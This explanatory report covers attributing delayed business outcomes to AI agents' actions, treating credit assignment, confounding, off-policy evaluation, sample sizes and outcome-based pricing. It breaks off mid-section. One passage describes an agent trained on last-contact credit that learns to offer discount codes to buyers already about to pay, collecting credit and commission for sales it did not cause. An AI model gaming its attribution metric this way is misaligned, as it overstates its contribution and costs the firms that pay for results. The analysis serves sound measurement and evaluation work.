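# Attributing delayed business and research outcomes to the actions of AI agents

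## What does it mean to credit an outcome to an agent's action?

Attribution means deciding which earlier actions produced a later result, and how much each contributed. Advertisers try to work out which of several adverts led to a sale, and managers decide whose effort won a contract. Software now takes many of these actions. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, can write to a possible customer, answer questions, suggest a price and book a meeting. Suppose the customer signs five months later. The seller would like to know whether the agent's third email contributed, and how much. So would the firm that supplies the agent, if its fee depends on results. If the agent learns from its results, the attribution also determines which behaviour it repeats.

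### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its actions. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard setup, in which an agent observes part of its surroundings and takes an action, the action changes the state of those surroundings, and the agent may then receive a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. A person may have written that rule ("offer a discount to any buyer who has been silent for two weeks"), or it may be encoded in the learned weights of a neural network. An episode is one complete run from a starting point to an outcome, such as a game of chess or the pursuit of one sales lead (a potential buyer) from first contact to decision.

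Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value, so delay can weaken the signal even before anyone asks what caused the reward.

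The outcome is the delayed result that matters, such as a signed contract, a grant or a confirmed finding. Engineers often compute the reward from the outcome, but the two can differ. For example, a reward of 1 for each signed contract stays the same even if the customer cancels in the second month.

Credit assignment means deciding how much each earlier action contributed to an outcome. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky posed the problem in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues treat it as learning an action's influence over an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The online essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines it more loosely as turning feedback into improvements in strategy, and includes examples from elections and staff pay as well as machines.

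All of this depends on the word "contributed", which has an exact meaning in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect. For one lead and one possible action, a phone call, Y(1) is the outcome if the agent makes the call and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not, with everything before the call the same in both cases. The outcome is 1 for a purchase and 0 for none. The causal effect of the call on this lead is Y(1) − Y(0). Y(1) and Y(0) can each be 0 or 1, so only four cases are possible.

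| Y(1), with the call | Y(0), without it | Causal effect | What the lead does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Buys either way |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Buys in neither case |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | Buys because of the call |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | Would have bought, but the call puts them off |

A company that called the lead and made the sale knows that Y(1) was 1, but not whether the lead bought because of the call or would have bought anyway. That depends on Y(0), which here is the counterfactual outcome, what would have happened had the agent acted differently. No sales record contains it, however detailed the record is. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and they usually estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over many cases instead of the difference in a single case.

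Averages can mislead when there is a confounder, which is something that influences both the agent's choice of action and the outcome. For example, if the agent mostly calls people who have already looked at the price list, the people it calls will buy more often than the people it doesn't, even if the calls have no effect.

Reinforcement learning uses the action value, the expected return after taking a given action in a given state, as a proxy for the action's contribution. This value can be high simply because the agent was already in a good position, so it is not a measure of causal effect. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision problem in which the agent makes several moves but only the first matters: one choice leads to a reward of 1 whatever comes after, and the other leads to 0. After a good first move, every later action has a value of 1, even though none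 of them changes the outcome. Measuring an action's contribution requires subtracting the return that the alternative would have brought, which is again a counterfactual.

### Tasks that restart and tasks that happen once

For some tasks, the missing counterfactual is easy to estimate. Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty program. Its trainers can make a thousand copies of the starting files. In 500 copies they have the agent read the error log before it edits anything, and in the other 500 they withhold the log. Automatic tests mark each attempt as a pass or a fail within minutes. Each run shows only one of Y(1) and Y(0), but together the runs give a quite good estimate of the average of each. Because the copies were identical until the action, the difference between the two pass rates directly estimates the effect of reading the log.

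*The Credit Assignment Problem* calls learning by endless reruns "100% cheating", because anyone who can rerun the world already has a good model of it. The essay also points out that the idea of an episode assumes that the rewards in one run don't depend on actions outside it. That assumption holds for chess but not for markets, where a buyer whom the agent pestered in March may warn a colleague at another firm in June.

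A sale can't be rerun, because nobody can put the buyer back to the state they were in before the email arrived. Before the buyer decides, a competitor may cut its price, or the one enthusiast on the buyer's staff may change jobs. The seller sees a single outcome, months later, and has to work out which of dozens of earlier events contributed to it. Pignatelli and colleagues observe that as tasks approach real-world complexity, each action affects a smaller part of the outcome, which makes skill hard to tell from luck.

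*The Credit Assignment Problem* also distinguishes acting from predicting. A forecast of tomorrow's orders can be compared with the true figure the next day, which shows whether it was too high or too low. But when a program chooses which email to send, it gets feedback only on that email. Even if someone could match the reward perfectly to the action, the program would not have the result of the email it did not send, and so would have no standard for judging the result good or bad.

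People cope with these conditions because they have models of how their business works. In the essay's example, when a company's profit falls, its managers can split the figure into sales and production costs, trace weak sales to a fault in the product, and set aside the part caused by a bad economy. This kind of credit assignment relies on prior knowledge, so its accuracy depends on how accurate that knowledge is.

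Code and sales differ only in degree. Code also has late outcomes, such as whether a fix still works after a year of other people's changes, which no test can show when the fix is made. Customer support is somewhere in between. Nobody can rerun a conversation, but a large firm has thousands of similar ones and learns quickly how most of them ended.

### A payment rule, a causal effect and a training signal

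In business, attribution usually means dividing credit by an agreed rule. A last-contact rule gives all the credit to whichever advert, email or salesperson reached the customer last before the sale. Other rules split it. In Adobe's *Attribution Example 2*, a worked exercise for users of its marketing software, the system splits credit for one successful deal between a trade show and a webinar, giving each half the deal and $3,000 of the revenue. The analyst can choose a different rule, and Adobe's *Attribution overview* advertises the ability to compare as many attribution models as the user likes. Switching models can change the webinar's credit without changing how much the webinar influenced the buyer.

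Some researchers have tried to base the rule for assigning credit on principles rather than custom. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, lists four properties that a fair rule for advertising channels should have and derives the only measure that satisfies all four. Two of the properties are that channels which behave alike get equal credit and that a channel which contributes nothing gets none. This measure is a real improvement on crediting the last contact, but it still depends on a causal question, because to tell whether a channel contributes nothing, the advertiser has to know what sales would have been without it.

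A payment rule can credit a sale to something that did not cause it. *Where did your last sale come from*, by the consultancy Softwire, describes a parent buying a pair of trainers for a daughter who has wanted them for some time. Her favourite singer wears them, her best friend has a pair, they are all over Instagram, and the parent has just been reminded of them by a television advert. At the checkout, a 10% discount code appears. A last-contact rule credits the sale to the code because it was the last contact, even though the parent was about to buy the trainers anyway.

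For example, suppose that 100 shoppers reach the checkout for trainers at $100, that 90 of them would pay the full price, and that 93 buy when the code appears and cuts the price to $90. The last-contact rule credits the code with 93 sales and $8,370 of revenue. The code's causal effect is three extra sales and a $630 loss of revenue, because the shop would have taken $9,000 without it. If an AI agent hands out the codes and its supplier earns a commission on credited revenue, the shop pays commission on all 93 sales, including 90 it would have made at full price anyway.

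In machine learning, attribution also supplies the signal that determines which behaviour training makes more likely. Braze, which sells marketing software that learns by reinforcement, uses the word this way in *The attribution dilemma*. It describes attribution as the way to credit the agent's earlier decisions for what customers do, good or bad, and ranks this among the most important and difficult things to get right. An agent trained on last-contact credit will tend to offer discount codes to people who are already about to pay, because those sales earn it credit. Companies are tempted to reuse this bookkeeping rule because their databases already hold a credited figure for every sale.

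### Outcome-based pricing in 2026

Until recently, sellers could tolerate loose attribution because the worst result was a badly divided advertising budget. In 2026, attribution became an issue in the contracts under which companies buy AI. According to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* (30 August), OpenAI began letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support request. In April, The Information had reported similar plans at Adobe, which was following the start-up Sierra and others.

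These offers differ widely in what they count as success. *Pricing AI products*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, separates charges for consumption (so much per unit of text that a model processes), for a completed task, and for a successful outcome. Salesforce, which sells customer relations software, lists transaction outcomes and business outcomes as separate things a customer can pay for, according to CX Today's *Salesforce's Outcome-Based Pricing*. A transaction outcome is an event such as a resolved support request, while a business outcome is a broader result such as higher revenue.

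Transaction outcomes are fairly easy to write into a contract. Fin, a customer service agent, costs 99 cents per resolved request, and by Stripe's account a request counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer worked or asks for no more help. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* reports a comparable rule for Salesforce's Help Agent, with no charge if the customer gives negative feedback or asks for a human. Both rules depend only on what a conversation log can show, but they are still conventions. Fin's rule counts a customer who gave up in disgust the same as one who got a good answer, and neither rule accounts for whether the customer would have found the answer on the help pages. Most buyers can probably tolerate that for a charge of under a dollar.

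Salesforce now negotiates custom contracts that base the price on how much its AI agents add to revenue or save in costs. 董, in *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”*, an account of the same reporting for a Chinese financial news site, describes how chief executive Marc Benioff explained the idea to investors. He wants to charge $2 because the AI brought the customer an extra $20 or $40, rather than because it completed some number of calls. The supplier would then take between five and ten cents of every added dollar. Added revenue is revenue with the AI minus revenue without it, and the customer's accounts contain only the first figure. The contract has to use a substitute for the second, perhaps last year's sales or a forecast, and any substitute involves a guess about what would have happened without the AI.

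董 reports that the coding company Cognition promises business customers up to $10 million in credit if its agent fails to deliver engineering work worth at least what they paid. To decide whether Cognition owes the credit, someone has to estimate what the work was worth.

Stripe has a commercial interest in all these forms of pricing because it sells billing software for them, and it is cautious about charging only for results. Its *AI pricing models* calls the appeal of such pricing "unbeatable" when the model works, but tells sellers to avoid it unless attribution is "provable and uncontested". It warns that disputes are "inevitable" where nobody can independently verify the results. Other Stripe guidance, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs*, explains that a sale may come from product changes, a marketing campaign or the time of year, and that customers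 may dispute who gets credit for it unless the contract has explicit rules.

Explicit rules are useful for billing because they settle who pays, and two companies can reasonably agree to a crude rule to avoid a dispute. But a rule that both sides accept may still credit the agent with sales it did not cause, and their agreement does not make the credited figure suitable for training. How far this holds back AI systems that learn from business results is a separate and harder question.

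### An example with a known answer

Constructing an example with a known true effect makes it possible to check a method's answer. In this example, a software company receives 2,000 sales leads a year, and 10% of them become customers. An AI sales agent handles the correspondence. Each episode covers one lead from first contact to decision. During an episode, the agent may offer a tailored demonstration, which shows the software doing the lead's own kind of work. The company learns six months later whether the lead has signed.

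Here Y(1) is the lead's decision if the agent offers the demonstration, and Y(0) is the decision if it does not. The true effect of the offer, averaged over all the leads, is to raise the chance of a signature by 1 percentage point. For most leads it changes nothing, because they would have signed without it or would not have signed even with it.

Nobody at the company knows the one-point figure. The company has only its records, which show who received the offer and who signed. They may also show that the agent made the offer mostly to firms with money to spend, which were more likely to sign anyway.

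## Why can records of past actions mislead?

The software company would overestimate the effect of its demonstrations if it simply compared the leads that received an offer with the leads that did not. Its records might show that about 18% of the first group signed, against 6% of the second, a difference of nearly 12 percentage points, when the true effect of a demonstration is 1 point. This error can occur even if every record is correct, because the two groups differed before the agent offered anything.

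### Splitting the observed difference

Let A = 1 for a lead that received the offer and A = 0 for one that did not, and let E[Y(0) | A = 1] mean the average of Y(0) among the leads with A = 1. The difference that the company observes is

E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]

The missing counterfactual is E[Y(0) | A = 1], the rate at which the leads with the offer would have signed without it. Subtracting this quantity and adding it back changes nothing in total, but it splits the difference into two parts:

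observed difference = (E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 1]) + (E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0])

The first bracket is the average causal effect of the offer on the leads that received it. The second is the selection bias, which is the difference there would have been between the two groups even if the agent had offered no demonstrations.

Suppose that 30% of the company's 2,000 leads are ready buyers, who have a budget and a deadline, and the other 70% are browsers. Without a demonstration, 24% of the ready buyers and 4% of the browsers sign. The agent uses cues that the records omit, such as the tone of an email, and offers demonstrations to 80% of the ready buyers and 20% of the browsers.

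| | Offer | No offer |
|---|---|---|
| Ready buyers | 480 | 120 |
| Browsers | 280 | 1,120 |
| All leads | 760 | 1,240 |
| Expected signatures if nobody saw a demonstration | 480 × 0.24 + 280 × 0.04 = 126.4 | 120 × 0.24 + 1,120 × 0.04 = 73.6 |
| Signing rate if nobody saw a demonstration | 16.6% | 5.9% |

The selection bias is 16.6 − 5.9, or about 10.7 points. If a demonstration adds 1 point for both types of lead, the group with the offer signs at 17.6% and the observed difference is 11.7 points. If a demonstration instead puts people off and subtracts 1 point, that group signs at 15.6% and the difference is 9.7 points. Either figure would lead a manager to order more demonstrations, which in the second case would lose sales.

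More data does not correct this error. With 2,000 leads, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 11.7 points extends about 3 points either way. With 200,000 leads, it narrows to roughly 11.4 to 12.0, so the company becomes far more certain of an estimate that is still wrong by 10.7 points.

### Where an agent's confounders come from

The example depends on the agent using cues that nobody stores. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) points out that such cues are common. Doctors base treatment partly on how a patient looks and talks, but seldom record these details, and even automated systems at technology firms act on inputs that their engineers do not log. A sales agent built on a language model may read a whole email thread and the lead's website before it chooses, while the customer database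 stores only the date of the offer. Storing the full text is better, but an analyst still has to turn a remark like "the board signed off on this last week" into a variable before adjusting for it.

People also intervene. A sales manager who notices a promising lead may call the buyer or tell the agent to offer the demonstration. Any sale then follows both the agent's action and the manager's attention, and both happened because the lead was promising.

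Market conditions can change an agent's behaviour and its results at the same time. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) gives the examples of product launches and holiday shopping, when companies advertise most and customers would be buying anyway. Similarly, a sales agent might offer more demonstrations in December because more leads write to it then, and those leads may be hurrying to spend the rest of a yearly budget.

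The agent's own earlier actions cause a subtler problem. Suppose a friendly email in March draws a warm reply, which prompts the agent to offer a demonstration in April. To measure the demonstration's effect, an analyst should compare leads that replied equally warmly, because the reply is a confounder. But holding the reply fixed would remove part of the email's effect, since the email works partly through the reply. The analyst therefore has to estimate each action's effect separately, adjusting for what came before that action.

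### When adjustment works and when it does harm

If the database recorded which leads were ready buyers, the company could compare leads of the same type. Ready buyers sign at 25% with a demonstration and 24% without, and browsers at 5% and 4%, so both comparisons give the correct effect of 1 percentage point. For this to work, the recorded variables must capture everything that influences both the action and the outcome, a condition statisticians call unconfoundedness. Each group of leads with the same record must also include some that received the offer and some that didn't. If an agent always offers demonstrations to ready buyers, the company has no ready buyers without an offer to use for comparison.

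Both conditions are easier to meet when the analyst knows the rule behind the actions. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes a casino that had sent customers promotions based on their recorded gambling. Nair and colleagues (2017) knew the casino's targeting rule and used it to get unbiased estimates of how customers responded. They built a new targeting policy partly on those estimates, and in a field experiment it earned more additional profit than the alternatives. The same approach could suit an AI agent, provided its operator stores every input and the probability of each choice.

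A partial record can remove little of the selection bias. Suppose the database shows who has visited the price list, and that 70% of ready buyers and 20% of browsers have done so. Assume that the visit itself affects neither the agent's choice nor the purchase. Comparing visitors with visitors and non-visitors with non-visitors, then averaging over the leads that received the offer, lowers the bias only from 10.7 points to 9.4, because within each group the agent still offers far more demonstrations to the ready buyers.

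Adjustment can also create a bias where there was none. Suppose the agent decides whether to offer each demonstration by tossing a coin, so that a plain comparison gives the right answer. An analyst looks only at leads that reached a second meeting, assuming they are equally serious. Ready buyers reach a second meeting 80% of the time with or without a demonstration, while browsers do so 50% of the time after a demonstration and only 10% otherwise. Among leads at a second meeting, ready buyers therefore make up 77% of those without a demonstration but 41% of those with one. The signing rates for these leads are 19.5% without a demonstration and 13.1% with one. A demonstration that raises every lead's chance of signing by one percentage point thus appears to lower the signing rate by more than 6 points. If the analyst adds the leads without a second meeting as a separate group and averages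 across the two groups, the demonstration still appears to lower the rate by about 2.8 points.

The mistake was to adjust for something that the demonstration had influenced. It is safer to adjust only for what was settled before the action, but even this can increase bias. Suppose the agent offers fewer demonstrations on days when the technical staff are busy, and the staff's diary has no other connection with sales. Offers then depend partly on luck, which reduces the bias from the hidden cues. Adjusting for the diary removes that luck, so the hidden cues explain more of the remaining variation in offers, and the bias grows.

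### What happened when advertisers checked

Advertising is the best test of whether records of past actions mislead, because advertisers have both detailed records and large experiments on the same campaigns. It also resembles the sales example, since advertising systems target people who are likely to buy.

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports tests of the advertisements that eBay bought beside search results. When eBay stopped advertising on searches for its own name on two search engines while continuing on Google, 99.5% of the traffic from those advertisements came back through unpaid results. Lewis and colleagues explain this with the example of someone who searches for "ebay shoes" and is very likely to buy shoes on eBay however much eBay advertises. For searches that did not mention eBay, the company switched off its Google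 advertisements in some US regions and left them on elsewhere. Conventional estimates from the records put the return on this spending above 4,100%, or above 1,600% after adjusting for region and time, but the return measured in the experiment was −63%.

eBay's records were regional totals, so a defender of adjustment could reply that richer data on individuals would have fixed the problem. Two studies at Facebook tested this. The first, *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019), by Gordon, Zettelmeyer and two colleagues, used 15 experiments with 500 million observations of users. Gordon and Zettelmeyer (2016), presenting the data earlier, gave the size of each experiment as between 2 million and 150 million users. Adjusting for a long list of demographic and behavioural variables often failed to reproduce the experimental results.

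Because fifteen campaigns might have been unusual, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the exercise with 663 experiments. In each one, Facebook randomly divided an advertiser's target audience into a test group, which could see the campaign, and a control group, which could not. When the campaign won the auction for a slot in front of a control user, Facebook showed the runner-up's advertisement instead. Comparing the two groups gives the campaign's causal effect. The researchers then ignored the control group, as if there had been no experiment, and compared people in the test group who had seen the advertisement with those who had not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 recorded features, including Facebook's own prediction of whether a user would do what the advertiser wanted.

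They adjusted in two ways. Propensity score matching estimates each user's probability of seeing the advertisement, sorts users into 100 bands by that probability, and compares viewers with non-viewers inside each band. Double machine learning trains one model to predict who sees the advertisement and another to predict who buys, then tests whether the two models' prediction errors are related. The results below are median lifts, where a lift is the number of extra actions as a percentage of the number viewers would have taken without the advertisement.

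| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better, but its estimates still differed from the experimental results by more than chance would explain for about three quarters of the 1,673 outcomes. The median experiment covered more than 7 million people, so small samples were not the cause. Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors to the data rather than the models. Who sees an advertisement depends on the state of an auction at that moment, including rival bids, which platforms typically do not record. Analysts face much the same problem when an agent reads a live conversation but stores only a one-line summary.

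These results may not carry over directly to agents, because the sample contains only large campaigns by advertisers who chose to experiment, and one advertisement has a very small effect on one person. In an example that Lewis and colleagues base on 19 experiments at Yahoo, a successful campaign raises sales by $0.35 per customer, while sales vary between customers with a standard deviation of $75. The campaign therefore explains 0.00054% of the variation in sales. An analyst would hardly notice a hidden cause that explained 0.01% of the variation, although that is more than ten times the campaign's share. In studies of schooling and wages, by contrast, the bias is only about an eighth of the effect. An agent's action that raised the chance of a sale by 30 percentage points would still look good after subtracting a selection bias of 10.7 points, but most emails probably have a much smaller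 effect.

Many in the advertising industry thought its effects were easy to measure. The 2013 draft of *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* quotes the president of comScore, a large supplier of advertising data, who in 2008 called measurement "straightforward". The method was to find out who saw the advertisement and compare their purchases with everyone else's. It gave estimated improvements of as much as 300%, which would imply that companies everywhere were advertising far too little.

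Records are more trustworthy when the people choosing the actions could not target them precisely. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) studied 288 brands of packaged goods. American advertisers buy as much as 80% of television time well in advance, often in bulk, so they cannot easily respond to a sudden rise in demand in one city. Shapiro and colleagues argue that the differences in advertising that remain after adjusting for store, season, month and prices are close to random. They estimate that 1% more advertising raises sales by 0.014% for the median brand, while averages in earlier reviews of published studies were above 0.15%. They had no experiment on the same campaigns to test their estimates, so their argument depends on how well they understood the market for television time. Most sales agents can choose whom to contact more precisely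 than these advertisers could choose where to advertise, so their records are usually less trustworthy in this respect.

### Evaluating a whole policy from old records

A company usually wants to know more than the effect of one demonstration. It wants to know whether a new policy, applied from first contact to decision, would do better than the one it has. Off-policy evaluation answers this from records made under the old policy, by giving more weight to the episodes that the new policy would have made more common. If the old agent offered demonstrations to 20% of leads with a certain history and the new one would always offer them, each recorded lead with that history and an offer counts five times. Over a longer episode the weights multiply:

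weight = (new probability of action 1 ÷ old probability of action 1) × (new probability of action 2 ÷ old probability of action 2) × …

One problem is that few recorded episodes match a new policy for many steps in a row. Another is that the weights rely on unconfoundedness at every step, meaning that, given the recorded history, the old agent's choice must not have depended on anything else that affects later results.

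When the records may omit something that influenced both the action and the outcome, an analyst can ask how strong that hidden cause would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The usual measure is Γ (gamma), which limits how far the hidden cause can multiply the odds of an action among cases with the same recorded history. A Γ of 1 means it has no influence on the action, while a Γ of 2 means it could move the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. For each Γ, the analyst works out the best and worst results consistent with the records.

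In the sales example, a hidden cause with a Γ of about 3.4 could explain the entire 11.7 points, even if the demonstration had no effect on the leads that received it. The real Γ is 16, because the odds of an offer are 4:1 for ready buyers and 1:4 for browsers. Γ cannot be calculated from the records, so the analyst has to judge it from knowledge of how the agent chooses. An analyst who assumed a Γ of at most 2 would report a gain of at least 6.4 points and be badly wrong.

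The bias can build up quickly over several decisions. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which actions have no effect. A fair coin, hidden from the analyst, decides whether an episode ends well (heads) or badly (tails). At each step the agent chooses between two actions. With Γ = 1.5, it chooses action 1 about 55% of the time after heads and 45% after tails. For one-step episodes, off-policy evaluation estimates a success rate of 55% for action 1 and 45% for action 0. For ten-step episodes, it estimates 88% for always taking action 1 and 12% for always taking action 0. The true rate is 50% in every case. The bias grows with the number of steps because each choice is further evidence of how the coin fell, and even unlimited data would not remove it.

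They conclude that off-policy evaluation is almost always open to doubt if hidden causes can affect every decision. They get useful bounds by assuming that a hidden cause affects only one known decision, as when an expert makes the first judgement and others then follow a protocol. In a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they compared giving antibiotics on arrival with withholding them. The simulated doctors' first decision depended on unrecorded information with a Γ of 5. The bounds showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while a cruder bound stopped being informative at 1.75.

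The bounds can also cast doubt on a false result. In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, the standard estimate favoured the worse of two treatment plans because the simulated clinicians had given a speech device to the children they privately expected to benefit. With Γ set at 2, the bounds showed that the clinicians' hidden knowledge could account for all of the plan's apparent advantage.

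*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) argues that records of an old policy can still help evaluate a new one, even when a hidden cause affects both actions and outcomes at every step (confounding). If the hidden cause is drawn afresh at each step, like an unexpected shock to the oil supply, errors do not build up in the same way as when it persists. An analyst can further tighten the bounds on the new policy's result by assuming a limit on how much the hidden cause affects what happens next. With such limits, the new policy's worst case beat the old policy's result at every level of confounding tested in two of four test problems, one of them 20 steps long. In cases like these, a company could reject the old policy without knowing exactly how good the new one is.

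*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) also obtains bounds for decisions that continue indefinitely, assuming that past actions do not influence the hidden cause. More confounded records bring the estimates closer to the true bounds but never narrow those bounds to a single value.

In sales, the hidden cause usually persists, which is the unfavourable case. A buyer with an approved budget in March usually still has it in June, and the agent may respond to signs of it in every message. Bruns-Smith compared bounds that assume a fresh hidden cause at each step with those of Namkoong and colleagues, which allow the cause to persist, on four problems with confounding at the first step only. The bounds that assume a fresh cause showed the new policy to be better than the old in three problems, and the bounds that allow persistence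 did so in one. Part of this gap arises because the two approaches measure Γ differently, but in two of the problems the bounds that allow persistence were too loose to use even with the same value of Γ. For a sales agent that makes dozens of contacts over several months, old records could therefore rule out a policy only if its results were very poor or if some of the agent's choices had been random.

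## How many outcomes does it take to detect what an action did?

Randomisation would solve the software company's confounding problem. Suppose the agent tosses a coin for each new lead and offers a demonstration only on heads. On average, both groups then contain the same mix of ready buyers and browsers, so the difference between their signing rates is an unbiased estimate of the demonstration's effect. The estimate is still noisy, because in any one trial a few extra ready buyers may end up in one group, or a few wavering buyers may happen to sign in one group and not the other. When the true effect is 1 percentage point, these chance differences can easily be larger than the effect.

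### The arithmetic for two groups

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%, and they usually count an effect as detected if a difference that large would turn up less than 5% of the time without any effect. With outcome rates of p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

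The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. The next part measures how much a yes-or-no outcome varies by chance. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

For a rise from 10% to 11%, n is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0979) ÷ 0.0001, or about 14,700 leads per group. The company gets 2,000 leads a year, so filling both groups would take almost 15 years.

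| Signing rate without and with the action | Leads needed per group | Time to collect both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 10 weeks |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 8 months |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 | 15 years |
| 10% and 10.5% | 57,800 | 58 years |

A trial that used one year's leads, with 1,000 in each group, would have only about 11% power to detect the one-point effect. Its 95% confidence interval would extend 2.7 points on either side of the estimate, and some trials of this size would produce an estimate with the wrong sign.

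The same formula applies to an agent that repairs programs, but its trainers can run 29,400 attempts on identical copies of a program, perhaps in a day if they have enough machines. The company can't increase its number of buyers on demand. Over 15 years its product, its competitors and the agent itself would also change, so data from the early leads would be of little use for estimating the effect of a demonstration at the end. That many leads would be needed to measure the effect of just one action, and each lead's decision may follow dozens of actions.

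Having few outcomes is much less of a problem when an action has a large effect. If demonstrations doubled the signing rate, the company could detect this with ten weeks of leads, after waiting the six months those leads take to decide. But an agent that already sells competently probably has few improvements that large left to discover.

### When leads share the same luck

The formula assumes that each lead's outcome is independent of the others, but a recession or a rival's price cut can change hundreds of decisions at once. Such shared shocks can make the effective sample size far smaller than the number of records. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the data.

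Suppose the company's 2,000 leads come from 20 regions, with 100 leads in each, and the agent offers demonstrations to everyone in ten regions and to nobody in the other ten. The effective sample size is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the number of leads, m is the number in each group, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two leads in the same group. If r is 0.05, the 2,000 leads are worth 2,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 336. The trial that needed 15 years now needs 88. More leads from the same regions would hardly help, because with 20 groups and this correlation the effective sample size can never exceed 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400.

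A correlation of 0.05 is fairly strong for sales. It means that regional signing rates typically differ from the 10% average by 6 or 7 percentage points. But much weaker correlations matter when the groups are large. Companies often move every lead to a new version of an agent on the same day and then compare this year's sales with last year's, which makes each year one large group. If market conditions typically shift the yearly signing rate by 3 percentage points, the correlation is 0.01, and a year of 2,000 leads provides about as much information as 95 independent leads.

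The company can avoid this loss by varying the action within each group. If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to offer each lead a demonstration, a slump in one region lowers the signing rate both with and without an offer, so it cancels out of the difference between them. The 2,000 leads then provide about as much information as 2,000 independent leads. The slump does not cancel out if it changes the effect of a demonstration, for instance because nothing can persuade buyers who have no budget. In that case, the trial measures the average effect under the conditions at the time.

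### When the records come from another policy

Old records also lose information when a company uses them to evaluate a new policy. Off-policy evaluation weights the recorded episodes unequally, which reduces the effective sample size to about

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Ten records count as ten if their weights are equal, but as only one if a single record has all the weight.

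Long episodes make the weights very unequal. Suppose an episode contains 20 choices between two options, such as a short or a long email. The old agent chose at random each time, and the company wants to evaluate a new agent that always makes the same choice at a given step. An old episode is useful only if all 20 choices match the new agent's, which happens about once in a million episodes (2²⁰). A year's 2,000 records would almost certainly contain no match.

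Policies that resemble the old one are easier to evaluate. If the new agent took its preferred option 60% of the time at each step, the 2,000 records would be equivalent to about 910. At 80%, they would be equivalent to about four. The formula can overestimate this number when it uses only the recorded weights, because episodes with the largest weights may be too rare to appear in the records.

One way around this is to change a single decision and leave the other 19 as they were. Half the old episodes then match the new policy, so about 1,000 of the 2,000 records can be used to evaluate it. But this limits the company to improving its agent in small steps, which usually have small effects.

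### When a few outcomes outweigh the rest

So far the example has counted only whether each lead signed. If the outcome is revenue instead, one large contract can be worth more than a hundred small ones. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, are an extreme case. A fund can lose money on most of its investments and still do well because one of them returned fifty times its cost.

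Suppose the software company wins 200 customers a year, of whom 199 pay $10,000 and one pays $2 million. If the customers are split at random into two groups of 100, the group with the large contract brings in $2.99 million and the other $1 million. Whatever the agent did differently for the first group will seem to have roughly tripled revenue, even if it had no effect.

For an outcome measured in dollars, each group needs about

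n = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

Here revenue per lead averages about $2,000, with a standard deviation of about $44,800. Detecting a 10% rise in that average, or $200, would take 790,000 leads per group, and the company would need almost 800 years to collect enough leads. Detecting a 10% rise in the signing rate would take 14,700 leads per group.

An analyst could get a steadier average by counting any contract above $50,000 as $50,000. This is sensible if the agent's actions affect all customers similarly. But if an action works by attracting very large buyers, who may bring in half the revenue, the capped average would miss most of its benefit.

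### Twenty-five advertising experiments

Large advertisers have far more outcomes than the software company, and they still struggle to measure what their campaigns achieve. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 experiments on Yahoo's advertising network, 19 by retailers and six by financial firms. The advertisers were all large American companies, and they spent a total of $2.8 million on the campaigns. The median campaign cost $75,000, lasted 14 days and reached more than a million people. Each experiment had a randomised control group, and the retailers could link people to their purchases in shops and online.

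The main difficulty was how much sales varied from person to person. In the median campaign, the standard deviation of sales was 9.83 times the mean, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. For comparison, a yes-or-no outcome with a 10% success rate has a standard deviation three times its mean.

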